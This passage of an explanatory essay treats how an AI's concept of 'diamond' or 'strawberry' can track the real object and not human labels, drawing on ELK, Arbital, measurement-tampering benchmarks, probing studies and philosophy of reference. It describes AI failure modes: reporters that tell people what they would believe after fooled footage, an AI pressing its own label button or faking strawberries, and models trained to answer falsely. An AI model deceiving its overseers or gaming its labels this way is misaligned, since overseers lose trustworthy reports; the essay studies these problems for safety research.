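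Even with unlimited computation, the method would not guarantee that a word kept its referent. Suppose a robot's old model has two states, "diamond" and "empty", which the robot tells apart by whether its camera shows a sparkle. Its new model adds a third state for a glass copy that sparkles just as much. If nothing the robot can do would reveal the difference between the diamond and the copy, the best map sends both to the old state "diamond", and the robot assigns the copy the same utility as diamond. The map depends only on how the two models behave, and neither model records which stones people had in front of them when they used the word "diamond".

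### Starting from the stones

The natural-kind standard uses exactly that record. For "diamond", it has four steps:

1. List human encounters with diamonds. Miners sorted them, cutters split them, jewellers set them in rings and engineers fixed them to drill bits. The list should also include stones that people examined and rejected.
2. Locate those encounters in the AI's model, whatever its physics.
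3. Find the structure that most of the accepted stones share and that explains why they are hard and brilliant.
4. Apply the word to everything with that structure, including stones nobody has seen.

The third step contributes the most to finding diamond. In present-day terms, each carbon atom in a diamond is bonded to four others, and the bonds form a rigid network in every direction, which makes the stone hard. The bonds also hold their electrons too tightly to absorb visible light, so a pure stone is clear. Light travels 2.42 times more slowly in diamond than in empty space, which bends it so sharply that much of it reflects around inside a well-cut stone before coming out through the top.

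An AI can check which parts of this structure matter by working out what would happen if they were different. If the same atoms were arranged as graphite, the stone would be soft and black, so the arrangement matters. If every nucleus had an extra neutron, the stone would look and feel the same, so the number of neutrons doesn't matter.

The same four steps give a different description in each theory of physics:

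| The AI's physics | What the third step finds |
|---|---|
| Basic atoms | A network of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others |
| Nuclei and electrons | A network of nuclei with six protons, joined by shared electrons |
| Quantum fields | A lasting pattern in the fields that behaves like that network |
| A theory nobody has thought of yet | Whatever explains the hardness and brilliance of the same stones |

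The stones on the jeweller's bench stay the same when the AI changes its theory of them, so the AI can repeat the procedure after every change. With the written definition, the AI has to find carbon atoms in its new model before it can count anything. Someone could add a rule for finding them, but it would have to work in theories that person had never imagined. Pointing to samples of carbon and asking what they have in common is one of the few ways to write such a rule.

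The procedure would even give AIXI-atomic a better target. On its mistaken hypothesis, all jewellers and the stones they have handled are part of the simulation, so nobody in the simulation has ever pointed at a diamond outside it. "Diamond" would therefore refer to a pattern inside the simulation, and an agent trying to produce more of that pattern would be trying to make real diamonds.

The second step is the weak point because the AI's new model may also lack a ready-made variable for people or speech. Arbital describes a similar difficulty for an agent that is supposed to consult its programmers when unsure what its goal means. If the agent's definition of a programmer includes carbon atoms, and the agent now finds only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

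A commenter on the Arbital article thinks this difficulty comes from the toy example, which leads people to write down a model of the world and define diamond within it. A more realistic system would learn what "programmer" means from its observations. It could use the same learning process under a new theory of physics, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably change along with the rest. This is a good reply to the problem of changing physics, but it assumes that the system learned the right referent to begin with. A human simulator would carry its mistake into the new theory just as smoothly.

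The second step still has a fixed starting point, because photographs and gemmologists' reports reach the AI in the same form whatever it believes about matter.

### Borderline cases

Real materials show where the written definition and the natural-kind standard come apart, even under ordinary chemistry:

| Material | Does the four-carbon definition count it? | Does it have the structure of the named stones? |
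|---|---|---|
| Diamond made of carbon-13 | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory-grown diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Cubic zirconia | No | No |
| Moissanite | No | No |
| Lonsdaleite | Yes | In part |
| Surface atoms of a diamond | No | Yes, as parts of the stone |
| Neopentane gas | Yes, one atom per molecule | No |

Carbon-13 has one more neutron than the common form of carbon. About one carbon atom in ninety is carbon-13, so the stones that people first called diamond already contained it. Arbital raises the case of carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons and forms the same chemical bonds but is radioactive. Half the atoms in a stone made of it would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The standard counts such a stone as diamond for as long as it keeps its structure, even though its radioactivity would matter to a buyer.

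Cubic zirconia is zirconium oxide and contains no carbon. Jewellers have sometimes mistaken it for diamond, but the standard depends on what most of the named stones have in common, so a few mistakes don't change it. Moissanite is harder to rule out. It is a compound of silicon and carbon in which each atom is bonded to four atoms of the other element, and it is nearly as hard as diamond and bends light more. One of Arbital's suggestions is to search the AI's model for "things that are bound to four similar things", and a loose enough reading of "similar" would include moissanite. The third step excludes it, because replacing half the carbon with silicon changes both the hardness and the way the stone bends light.

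Lonsdaleite, found in some meteorites, is pure carbon with every atom bonded to four others. Its layers are stacked differently from those in ordinary diamond, so the crystal is hexagonal instead of cubic. Scientists sometimes call it "hexagonal diamond", but the name doesn't settle whether it counts as diamond, and the standard gives no clear answer. Lonsdaleite shares the bonding that explains diamond's hardness but lacks the cubic symmetry of the stones that jewellers handled, and the procedure doesn't specify how closely two crystals must match to have "the same structure".

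Atoms at the surface of a diamond have fewer than four carbon neighbours, so the written definition leaves them out. They make up less than a millionth of the atoms in a one-carat stone, but more than a tenth of those in a grain of diamond dust four nanometres wide. People apply the word "diamond" to whole stones, and the outer layer is part of a diamond as the peel is part of an apple.

Neopentane shows the opposite mistake. Each molecule of this gas has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, so the written definition counts it as a tiny amount of diamond. By the same definition, petrol contains some diamond, because one of its main ingredients, isooctane, also has a carbon atom of this kind.

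### How a US agency dropped "natural"

Laboratory-grown diamond is the one borderline case on which a public body has made a documented decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, publishes guidance for jewellers. According to National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018), the FTC's definition of diamond, dating from 1956, covered only natural minerals with isometric (cubic) crystals made almost entirely of carbon. The cubic requirement excludes lonsdaleite.

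Diamond Foundry, a company that sells laboratory-grown stones, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to remove the word "natural" from its definition of diamond, and in 2018 the FTC agreed. The reason given in the FTC's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) is that laboratory-made stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined diamonds are also diamonds. National Jeweler quotes the FTC's explanation that mined stones were the only diamonds on the market when the agency first adopted the definition.

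This reasoning follows the natural-kind standard. For decades every sample had come out of the ground, but the FTC did not conclude that a diamond must come out of the ground. The decision is limited evidence for the standard, though, because laboratory-grown diamonds match mined ones in appearance as well as in inner structure. Someone who thought that "diamond" refers to whatever looks and behaves like diamond would have made the same decision. It is therefore evidence only against making origin part of the definition.

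The FTC treated some other gems differently. The same guides define a pearl as something that forms in a mollusc without human involvement, so a cultured pearl cannot be called simply a "pearl". They also reserve the plain word "ruby" for mined stones, even though a laboratory can make rubies with the same properties.

Sellers of laboratory-grown diamonds must still make clear that the stones were not mined. Sara Yood of the Jewelers Vigilance Committee, a trade group, told National Jeweler that a seller who uses "diamond" without qualification is still talking about a natural one. Such rules are based on what buyers will assume, which can differ from what the word refers to. For example, an advertiser should not call a stone simply a "diamond" unless it has at least 17 polished facets, but the guides' own term for an uncut stone is "rough diamond".

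On July 20, 2026, the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, still carried the definition without the word "natural", and National Jeweler reported in September that the FTC was not due to review the guides until 2028. The trade is now arguing about what to call laboratory-grown stones. The board of CIBJO, the World Jewellery Confederation, decided that month that "synthetic" should be the only term for them, while accepting that national laws take precedence. *Russia Requires Lab-Growns Be Called "Synthetics"* (Bates, 2026) reports that Russia, Belgium and France require the word. Some in the trade hope that the FTC will follow. But CIBJO defines a synthetic stone as one with the same composition, properties and structure as its natural counterpart, so the two sides agree about what the stones are.

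A speaker at CIBJO's 2026 congress said that more than half of the engagement rings sold in the United States now have laboratory-grown diamonds. Many future speakers will therefore learn the word "diamond" from laboratory-grown stones. The third step will give the same answer for them, because these stones have the same structure as mined ones. An AI that had learned to recognise diamonds by their natural origin would be wrong about most new American engagement rings.

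### Three separate tasks

The diamond maximizer combines three tasks, and the natural-kind standard helps much more with some than with others. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, likewise argues that what researchers treat as one problem is a range of problems that need different methods.

One task is to identify the kind in the world that "diamond" refers to, whether or not anyone can find it in an AI. The standard does this well, because its answer holds up when theories of physics change, allows for mistaken labels and classifies most borderline materials correctly. But it relies on people to choose hardness and brilliance as the features to explain, and if they had chosen price, the third step would have given mines and marketing as the explanation.

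Researchers also have to find the part of the AI's model that represents that kind. Soares thinks it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds in it has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, although the match may be convoluted. With the standard, researchers know what to look for and can test a candidate variable by checking whether it explains how the named stones behave, but they still need a way to read the model. Arbital suggests restricting the AI to models written in a language of causes and categories, so that a program could look up the causes of human labels and run again whenever the model changed. But a model in such a language might still work by simulating some other program that nobody could read, and today's neural networks aren't written in such a language.

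The edge cases still have to be decided. The standard settles carbon-13 and moissanite but leaves lonsdaleite open. Arbital argues that redefining a word in terms of smaller parts can be a decision about what to value, and compares the question of carbon-14 to whether chimpanzees count as persons. It recommends that an AI facing several possible readings ask its programmers, instead of treating the readings as guesses at one true answer and averaging over them.

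How much an undecided case matters depends on what the AI is for. A reporter can tell the owner that the stone in the vault is lonsdaleite and explain how that differs from ordinary diamond. A diamond maximizer has to choose what to produce. If its goal counted lonsdaleite as diamond, and lonsdaleite took slightly fewer resources to make, it would make only lonsdaleite.

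## Human labels in the strawberry and diamond-vault examples

The procedure for finding diamond starts from stones that people accepted or rejected, but an AI receives only images and people's labels. A label depends on more than the stone, because the labeller has to see the stone, form a belief about it and press a key, and any of these steps can go wrong. An AI trained to predict labels may therefore learn to predict when people will call something a diamond, even if it isn't one.

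### From the farm to the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* imagines an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person, User1, places various objects on the pedestal. Another, User2, watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each press comes at the end of a chain of causes:

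farm → strawberry → User1 carries it over → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges that it is a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The developers mean the strawberry on the pedestal. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* discusses one way an AI could miss this, by learning a pattern of pixels that a picture could also match. Training the AI to look for the causes of its data removes that mistake, but the AI could still pick any cause in the chain that produces the data. If it picked User2's judgement, it could make a convincing plastic strawberry. If it picked the button press, it could build a small robot to push the button.

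Arbital argues that the later links predict the labels better. A later link already reflects the earlier ones, because strawberries usually lead User2 to see strawberries and so to press the button, and it also reflects anything that interferes along the way. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither strawberries nor User2's beliefs explain that label, but an AI that is only predicting presses can learn that they are more likely when there is a banana peel on the floor. Likewise, if a convincing fake strawberry gets into the training examples, User2's judgement predicts the press correctly where the presence of a strawberry does not. For an AI that understands the whole chain, the most accurate concept is always "whatever leads to a press".

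Developers might not notice this in time. An AI could understand fruit long before it understands psychology, so it would have the right concept during early tests and only later be able to form the one that fits the labels more accurately. The AI's own experiments would make the problem worse. If it wondered whether plastic strawberries count and tried one, User2 would press the button, and the AI would take that as a yes. Arbital suggests that the AI describe the doubtful case to its users and ask them about it. It also suggests that the AI stay close to the training examples, for instance by getting the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket.

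### What the vault's labellers see

Training a reporter for the SmartVault raises the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues suppose that people review the opening footage, the planned actions, and the footage that follows, then answer questions about what happened. To keep the answers reliable, the developers could use only simple scenes, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

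| Scene | Is the diamond there? | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage | No | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Scenes like the first two can't distinguish the reporters, but if a few like the last one get into the training set, training penalizes the direct translator for a correct answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator is in a sense the correct account of the labels, since the labels are what people concluded from the footage.

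### The price of ten wrong labels

Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes, and in 10 of them the camera showed false footage, so the labeller wrongly answered that the diamond was there. One standard way to compare two explanations of the same data is to add up the bits needed to specify each explanation and the bits needed to correct its mistakes, then prefer the one with the smaller total.

Predicting the labels from what the labeller believed produces no mistakes. Predicting them from whether the diamond was there produces 10, an error rate of 1%, and the corrections cost

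1,000 × [0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99)] ≈ 66 + 14 ≈ 81 bits,

after rounding. Most of the cost comes from the wrong labels, at about 6.6 bits each. The rest comes from the 990 correct ones, because a rule that is sometimes wrong can never predict a label with certainty. Human belief therefore wins unless it takes over 81 bits more to specify than the diamond's presence does.

Eighty-one bits is about as much as ten typed characters. A model of human sight and reasoning, written from scratch, would take vastly more bits. But a predictor that forecasts what people will do may already contain a variable for what people believe, and then the reporter only has to point to it. Picking one variable out of a billion takes about 30 bits, whether it stands for the diamond or for what people think about the diamond. If the predictor has a separate variable for each, both take the same number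 of bits to specify, and the ten wrong labels decide the choice in favor of the variable for what people believe, because it matches them.

Collecting more labels of the same quality makes this worse. A million scenes with a 1% error rate would add about 81,000 bits to the description length of the correct answer. Better labels help a great deal, since a single error in a million scenes adds only about 21 bits. Random slips matter less than fooled cameras, because an unpredictable slip adds the same number of bits to both explanations. With no errors, the labels fit both explanations equally well, so the one that is simpler to specify has the shorter total description.

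Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as the smaller problem and suggest several ways to reduce them. Developers could penalise a reporter only when a person is confident that its answer is wrong, and could train another AI to point out how that person might be mistaken. They could also find and then check or discard the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing scenes, which in the example would probably include the ten wrong ones. If 10,000 labels were enough to train a reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be good enough.

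### Penalties on the human simulator

With perfect labels, developers would have to favour the direct translator on some basis other than accuracy. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might do this, and for each they describe a situation in which developers would still end up with the human simulator.

A penalty on complexity looks like a promising way to favor the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the human model has a fixed size, and the definitions get longer as the predictor's model moves further from ours. The number of people in a room is easy to define in terms of solid bodies, but progressively harder in terms of molecules, atoms and fields. At some point the definition could become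 more complex than the whole model of how people think.

A penalty on computing time is more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator must compute everything a person would infer from the footage, whereas the direct translator can reuse the predictor's existing computations. But the inferences people make in the training scenes may be easy to simulate. Harder scenes would help only if they were hard for the simulator and not for the translator, and many hard problems, such as reading an encrypted message, would be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of scenes could give the translator a lasting advantage.

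"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on "downstream" variables, the ones the predictor computes last. The footage is computed after the events it shows. A direct translator can therefore answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, while a human simulator apparently has to wait for the footage. But a very careful thief might first rig the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either what people will believe or whether the diamond is safe will answer sooner than an honest one.

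In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one that uses a series of thefts. In each theft, the thief raises a screen showing false footage in front of the camera, faster than the time before. The camera catches the screen going up on the ninth attempt, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. Hardly anything in the vault has changed, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but may make it describe a very different world.

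According to Arbital, simply forbidding the AI to use its model of User2 might not work. The AI might come to define strawberries by a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal, one that amounts to "would look like a strawberry to User2", and so in effect still use the forbidden model. Arbital suggests the problem may still be solvable, for example by limiting how complex the concept of a strawberry can become once the AI has learned it well enough.

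These counterexamples matter a lot to someone who wants a guarantee, but much less to someone choosing a penalty for a particular AI. Christiano and colleagues think several of their techniques can handle the simplest versions of the human simulator, and say it is no longer clear that there is any fundamental obstacle.

### The best predictor is not the referent

The strawberry example is an objection to training an AI to predict labels and assuming that a word means whatever best predicts them. It isn't an objection to causal-historical theories, which have never included the claim that a word refers to the nearest cause of its use. If words did refer to their nearest causes, User2's "strawberry" would refer to a nerve signal in her finger, and a person who mistook a cow for a horse at dusk would be using "horse" correctly.

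This shows why the theories need a rule for choosing the farther cause. AI researchers have proposed several ideas that could serve as that rule, though mostly for other purposes.

### Where separate lines of evidence meet

People rarely know a thing through just one sense. User2 can see a strawberry, smell it, weigh it and eat it. Each of these starts its own causal chain, and the chains have the strawberry in common. Her visual impression and the press of the button lie on only one of them. This suggests the rule that a word refers to the last thing the chains share before they divide. The strawberry farm is also a common cause, but it comes earlier, so under this rule the word doesn't refer to it.

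Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Christiano describes the centre's later approach, mentions the same kind of evidence. Cameras in different positions show matching views of the diamond, which suggests that a real diamond is there. In the worked example, a second instrument would expose the ten wrong labels if faking the footage did not affect its readings. For example, a scale under the pedestal would register that the diamond was gone while the labeller still believed it was there.

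The rule works less well when all the evidence comes through people. A language model trained on text learns about diamonds mainly from what people wrote. If the writers share a mistaken belief, their reports agree, and the last common cause of those reports is the belief. A translator would do better to use instrument readings, or text from people who had handled the stones for different purposes.

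A thief can also fool several instruments at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and three colleagues, 2023) gives an example in Python code. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements check the list for something shiny, something hard and the word "Diamond". In one snippet, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, after other lines of code have made the vault report a diamond's shine and name. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is there.

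This doesn't count against the rule as a definition, because the word got its referent on earlier occasions when nobody was tampering with anything. But it does limit the rule's use in checking what is in the vault today. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, since a capable AI that searches for good-looking footage may find plans that defeat them all.

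### Labels as evidence about something else

Another idea is to treat each label as fallible evidence about an external thing. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposed this for an AI's goals and called it "external reference semantics". The AI treats its programmers' description of a good action as a guess about something external, rather than as a definition, and treats whatever they tell it as information about that thing.

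Yudkowsky gives an example with numbers. The AI is 90% confident that some action *X* is "Friendly", meaning roughly good for people. It also has estimates of how often programmers comment and how often they get it wrong. He spreads these over 100,000 possible worlds:

| | Programmer calls *X* Friendly | Programmer calls *X* unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
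| *X* is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer calls *X* Friendly, the AI's confidence that *X* is Friendly rises from 90% to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer calls *X* unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.90% sure that *X* is unFriendly. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence that *X* is Friendly rises slightly, to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions.

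The same arithmetic works for "the diamond is in the vault". A label makes the AI nearly certain of the answer, with a small chance that the labeller was wrong. Suppose the AI then learns that the camera was showing false footage. The labeller would have answered "yes" whether or not the diamond was there, so a human simulator would still answer "yes". But the label is no longer evidence about the diamond, so the AI's confidence goes back to 90%, and it should fall further if the AI counts the false footage as a sign of theft.

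This also changes the result of the worked example. An AI can predict all 1,000 labels correctly by reasoning from the diamond to the camera, then to the labeller's belief, and then to the label. It should expect the ten wrong labels when the footage is false, and it needs nothing extra to predict them. So an AI can predict labels by modelling what humans believe while still taking the word "diamond" to refer to the stone.

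But the AI must already know that the labels are about the stone. If it estimated the error rates in Yudkowsky's table by comparing the labels with various candidates for what they are about, it would find that labellers are least often wrong about their own beliefs. In his design, the programmers simply tell the AI that they are reliable sources on what is Friendly. He admits that this is circular but doesn't think the circularity is fatal. He also warns that if developers set up such a system carelessly, its goals will turn into stand-ins for whatever events can change them, as in the button problem.

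*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes a related method for language models. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight behind each example is, from poor to excellent. When they deploy the model, they ask it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate from the evaluators in its training data to one who knows everything relevant, but it might instead extrapolate to one who is merely very hard to fool.

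### Appearing for the normal reason

Christiano's 2022 proposal is a way to check whether the diamond is there without finding the variable that represents it. Developers collect scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, then look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, of why it predicts such consistent images. For a predictor that models physics in detail, the explanation might be that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new scene also shows a diamond, they check whether it does so for the same reason.

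If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because he designed the fake to reflect light in the same way. If he tampers with the camera, the image no longer comes from light in the vault. Christiano also imagines a thief who leaves an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond. Even this replica fails the test. The arrangement of atoms normally lasts because small disturbances can't break it up, but here someone planned a huge disturbance that would leave the arrangement unchanged.

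The replica shows that the normal-reason test and the natural-kind standard apply to different questions. The replica is a diamond because it has the structure of the stones that people named, but it is not the owner's diamond. So "Is there a diamond in the vault?" should get a "yes", and "Is my diamond still in the vault?" should get a "no". The normal-reason test suits the owner's question because it follows a particular stone through time.

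The normal-reason test has a clear advantage over predicting labels as a way to choose among causes, because it excludes a cause that produced the images in only a few odd scenes, however well that cause accounts for those scenes. But Christiano assumes that the diamond was there in every training scene, and the ten fooled scenes would violate that assumption. Putnam's rule tolerates a few bad samples because it depends on what most of the samples have in common. The normal-reason test would need some similar allowance.

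The test may also raise false alarms. If the owner moves the diamond to a new pedestal with mirrors around it, the image has a new explanation even though nothing is wrong. Most seriously, the Alignment Research Center says that it does not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and that finding explanations for a real predictor's behaviour may be impossible.

### Experiments on models that answer wrongly

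Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested parts of this problem on language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the models were trained to answer Bob's questions with the first digit of the sum too high by one. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's questions only, and tested them on Bob's.

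They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful settings. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%. A separate detector, which learned the models' normal activity and flagged departures from it, picked out Bob's questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

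So these models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. However, the probes were trained on correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when labellers are fooled. Mallen and colleagues also note that their labels were ambiguous. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could have learned either.

Roger and colleagues tested a setup closer to the diamond-vault example. Their diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted snippets of code, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted snippets where all three measurements indicate a diamond, one in five has no diamond. The task is to identify which of these snippets really have a diamond without seeing a true label for any untrusted snippet. Across this and three other datasets, their techniques mostly did better than simple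 baselines but fell short of the best achievable performance.

The more recent *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels. It searches for a set of answers that are consistent with one another and that the model can predict well from one another. On a task that models do much better than people, five annotators were right only 60% of the time. The unsupervised method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while prompting the model with the human labels failed to bring out its full ability. This is the most direct evidence that a model can retain its knowledge when human labels are bad, although the method succeeded without using those labels.

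Ignoring the labels also removes the connection to what people meant. The same paper includes a test in which the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The method inevitably failed, because nobody could work out from the model's general idea of a good poem that someone was using "better" in this way. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same weakness in more realistic tasks. When they asked models which political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. None of the methods they tested, including those that learn from labels on easier questions, was reliable when some other feature stood out more than truth, and combining methods helped only partly.

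Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how much the developers' choice of labelled cases matters. In a simple game, Jayabahu rewarded a model for telling a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, until it lied to the rival every time. He then trained a probe to read the true bit from the model's activity, using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006, which is almost perfectly wrong. This result could easily have given the impression that the model had stopped representing the truth.

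But when the model talks to an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so we can't tell from the labels which one the probe has learned. A score of 0.006 for detecting the truth is also a score of 0.994 for detecting the prescribed answer. A probe that Jayabahu trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival scored 1.000. In another model, two probes that were perfect on new conversations with the ally scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival.

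The mixed probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe. The secret bit was also written in the model's instructions, so the probe may only have found a stored copy. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the versions that Jayabahu tested lied reliably. The ally-only probe's failure matters more here because its training corresponds to the diamond-vault case with perfect labels. When a reporter is trained only on scenes where people can tell what happened, the truth and human belief agree in every training example.

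The equivalent of the mixed probe would be to include scenes that fool people but have correct labels. One way to get them, which Christiano and colleagues suggest, is to have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the scene, knowing what really happened. This would catch a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still answer "yes" after a theft that only an AI could have planned.

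## Jade, and the cow mistaken for a horse

A translator that traces "diamond" back to the stones people named still has to decide which of the stones' many shared properties matters. It also has to decide which uses of the word to ignore, because people have sometimes said "diamond" in response to things that were not diamonds. Philosophers' standard example of the first problem is jade, which turned out to be two minerals. Their standard example of the second is a cow that someone sees on a dark night and calls a horse. The problems need different treatment because the cow was never a horse, but there may have been no fact about whether a newly found mineral was jade until people decided.

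### One word, two minerals

People use "jade" for both jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Both are tough enough to carve into fine shapes. Putnam discussed the word to clarify that his rule doesn't require every kind to have a single hidden structure. Under the rule, a sample belongs to a kind if it shares its important properties with most of the samples people named. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, he wrote, there would have been two kinds of water. If the samples had a great many structures, their surface properties would decide what counted. He thought this was true of some diseases, whose typical cases share only symptoms.

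Taking "most" literally would give a strange result for jade. If 60 of every 100 named stones were nephrite, the other 40 would not be jade, and a rich new jadeite mine could make jadeite the only jade instead. Putnam avoids this by counting both minerals. But a translator then has to know when a second structure is a second kind of jade and when it is a different substance that only looks like jade, as XYZ shipped to Earth would only look like water. Putnam accepted that which properties are important depends on people's interests, so chemistry alone won't determine which structures count as jade.

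The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that people decided to count jadeite as jade, and that Putnam had the history wrong. Putnam wrote that the Chinese do not recognise a difference between jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade. According to Neil Levy's 2004 review of LaPorte's book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte replies that Chinese craftsmen had worked with nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite, and saw immediately that it was a different stone. They were like a visitor to Twin Earth who finds a familiar-looking liquid with an unfamiliar structure. After some debate, they extended their word for jade to the new mineral. LaPorte thinks the word had been vague until then, and that refusing to extend it would have been just as correct.

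He finds the same freedom in the names of other gems. People once used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, then extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. But they kept "ruby" for red stones and excluded stones of other colours with the same structure. So a shared structure was neither necessary for being jade nor sufficient for being a ruby.

Levy isn't convinced, because if Chinese speakers distinguish the two minerals when the difference matters to them, calling both "jade" may show no more than calling koalas "bears" does. A more sympathetic review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that experts persuaded the public that whales are not fish, but left the public's use of "jade" alone when they decided that jade was two kinds.

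The history of the European word "jade" causes trouble for any rule that fixes a word's reference by its first samples. The American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name* traces the word to a stone that Mesoamericans wore as a cure for colic. Sixteenth-century Spaniards called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin", and a French misprint turned this into "jade". By the mid-seventeenth century the supply had stopped. Europeans forgot the stone and gave its name to carvings arriving from China, which were traditionally made of nephrite. In 1863 the French chemist Damour found that one Chinese carving was made of a different mineral, which he named jadeite. In 1881 he found that the original Mesoamerican stone was jadeite too.

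A translator that considered only the first groundings would conclude that "jade" means jadeite and that Europeans had misnamed Chinese nephrite for two centuries. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Devitt's view that people ground a word many times gives a better result, because the later groundings in nephrite also count.

### A cow on a dark night

The cow example involves a mistake, whereas in the jade example people may have named every sample correctly. *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert, 1999) describes a simple causal theory on which a term stands for every kind of thing that ever causes someone to use it. If a cow on a dark night once made someone think "horse", then "horse" covers cows too and the person was right, so on this theory nobody could misapply a word. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory makes "horse" mean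 "horse or cow", with another "or" for each other kind of thing that causes its use.

The two problems can be stated as follows:

- The qua problem: people apply a word to samples *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, and two different kinds, *K* and *K′*, each contain all the samples. What makes the word refer to *K* and not to *K′*?
- The disjunction problem: members of *K* cause people to use a word, and so do some things outside *K*. What makes the word refer to *K* alone, and not to *K* together with those other things?

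"Qua" is Latin for "as". *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science* (Raatikainen, 2007) gives the example of an animal that is a tiger, a Siberian tiger, a feline and a mammal. Pointing at the animal does not show whether the speaker is naming it as a tiger or as one of the other kinds.

Perfect labels would not solve the qua problem, because correctly named samples can still belong to all the rival kinds. The disjunction problem is about which causes a theory should count, and not all of the causes it must exclude involve mistakes. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may make someone think of dogs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out, that person has no false belief, but a causal theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs rather than the question.

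A further problem is how far back to go along a single causal chain, as when choosing between a horse and its image on the retina. This resembles the choice between the strawberry and the button press. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober use the name "the hard problem" for the demand that one theory solve both this problem and the disjunction problem.

### Rival variables for "diamond"

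In an AI's world model, the qua problem takes the form of several variables that agree on every stone people had correctly called a diamond by 1950, before anyone had a reliable way to make diamonds in a laboratory:

| Candidate variable | Mined diamond | Graphite | Laboratory-grown diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any form of carbon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cubic crystal of carbon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cubic crystal of carbon that formed naturally | Yes | No | No |

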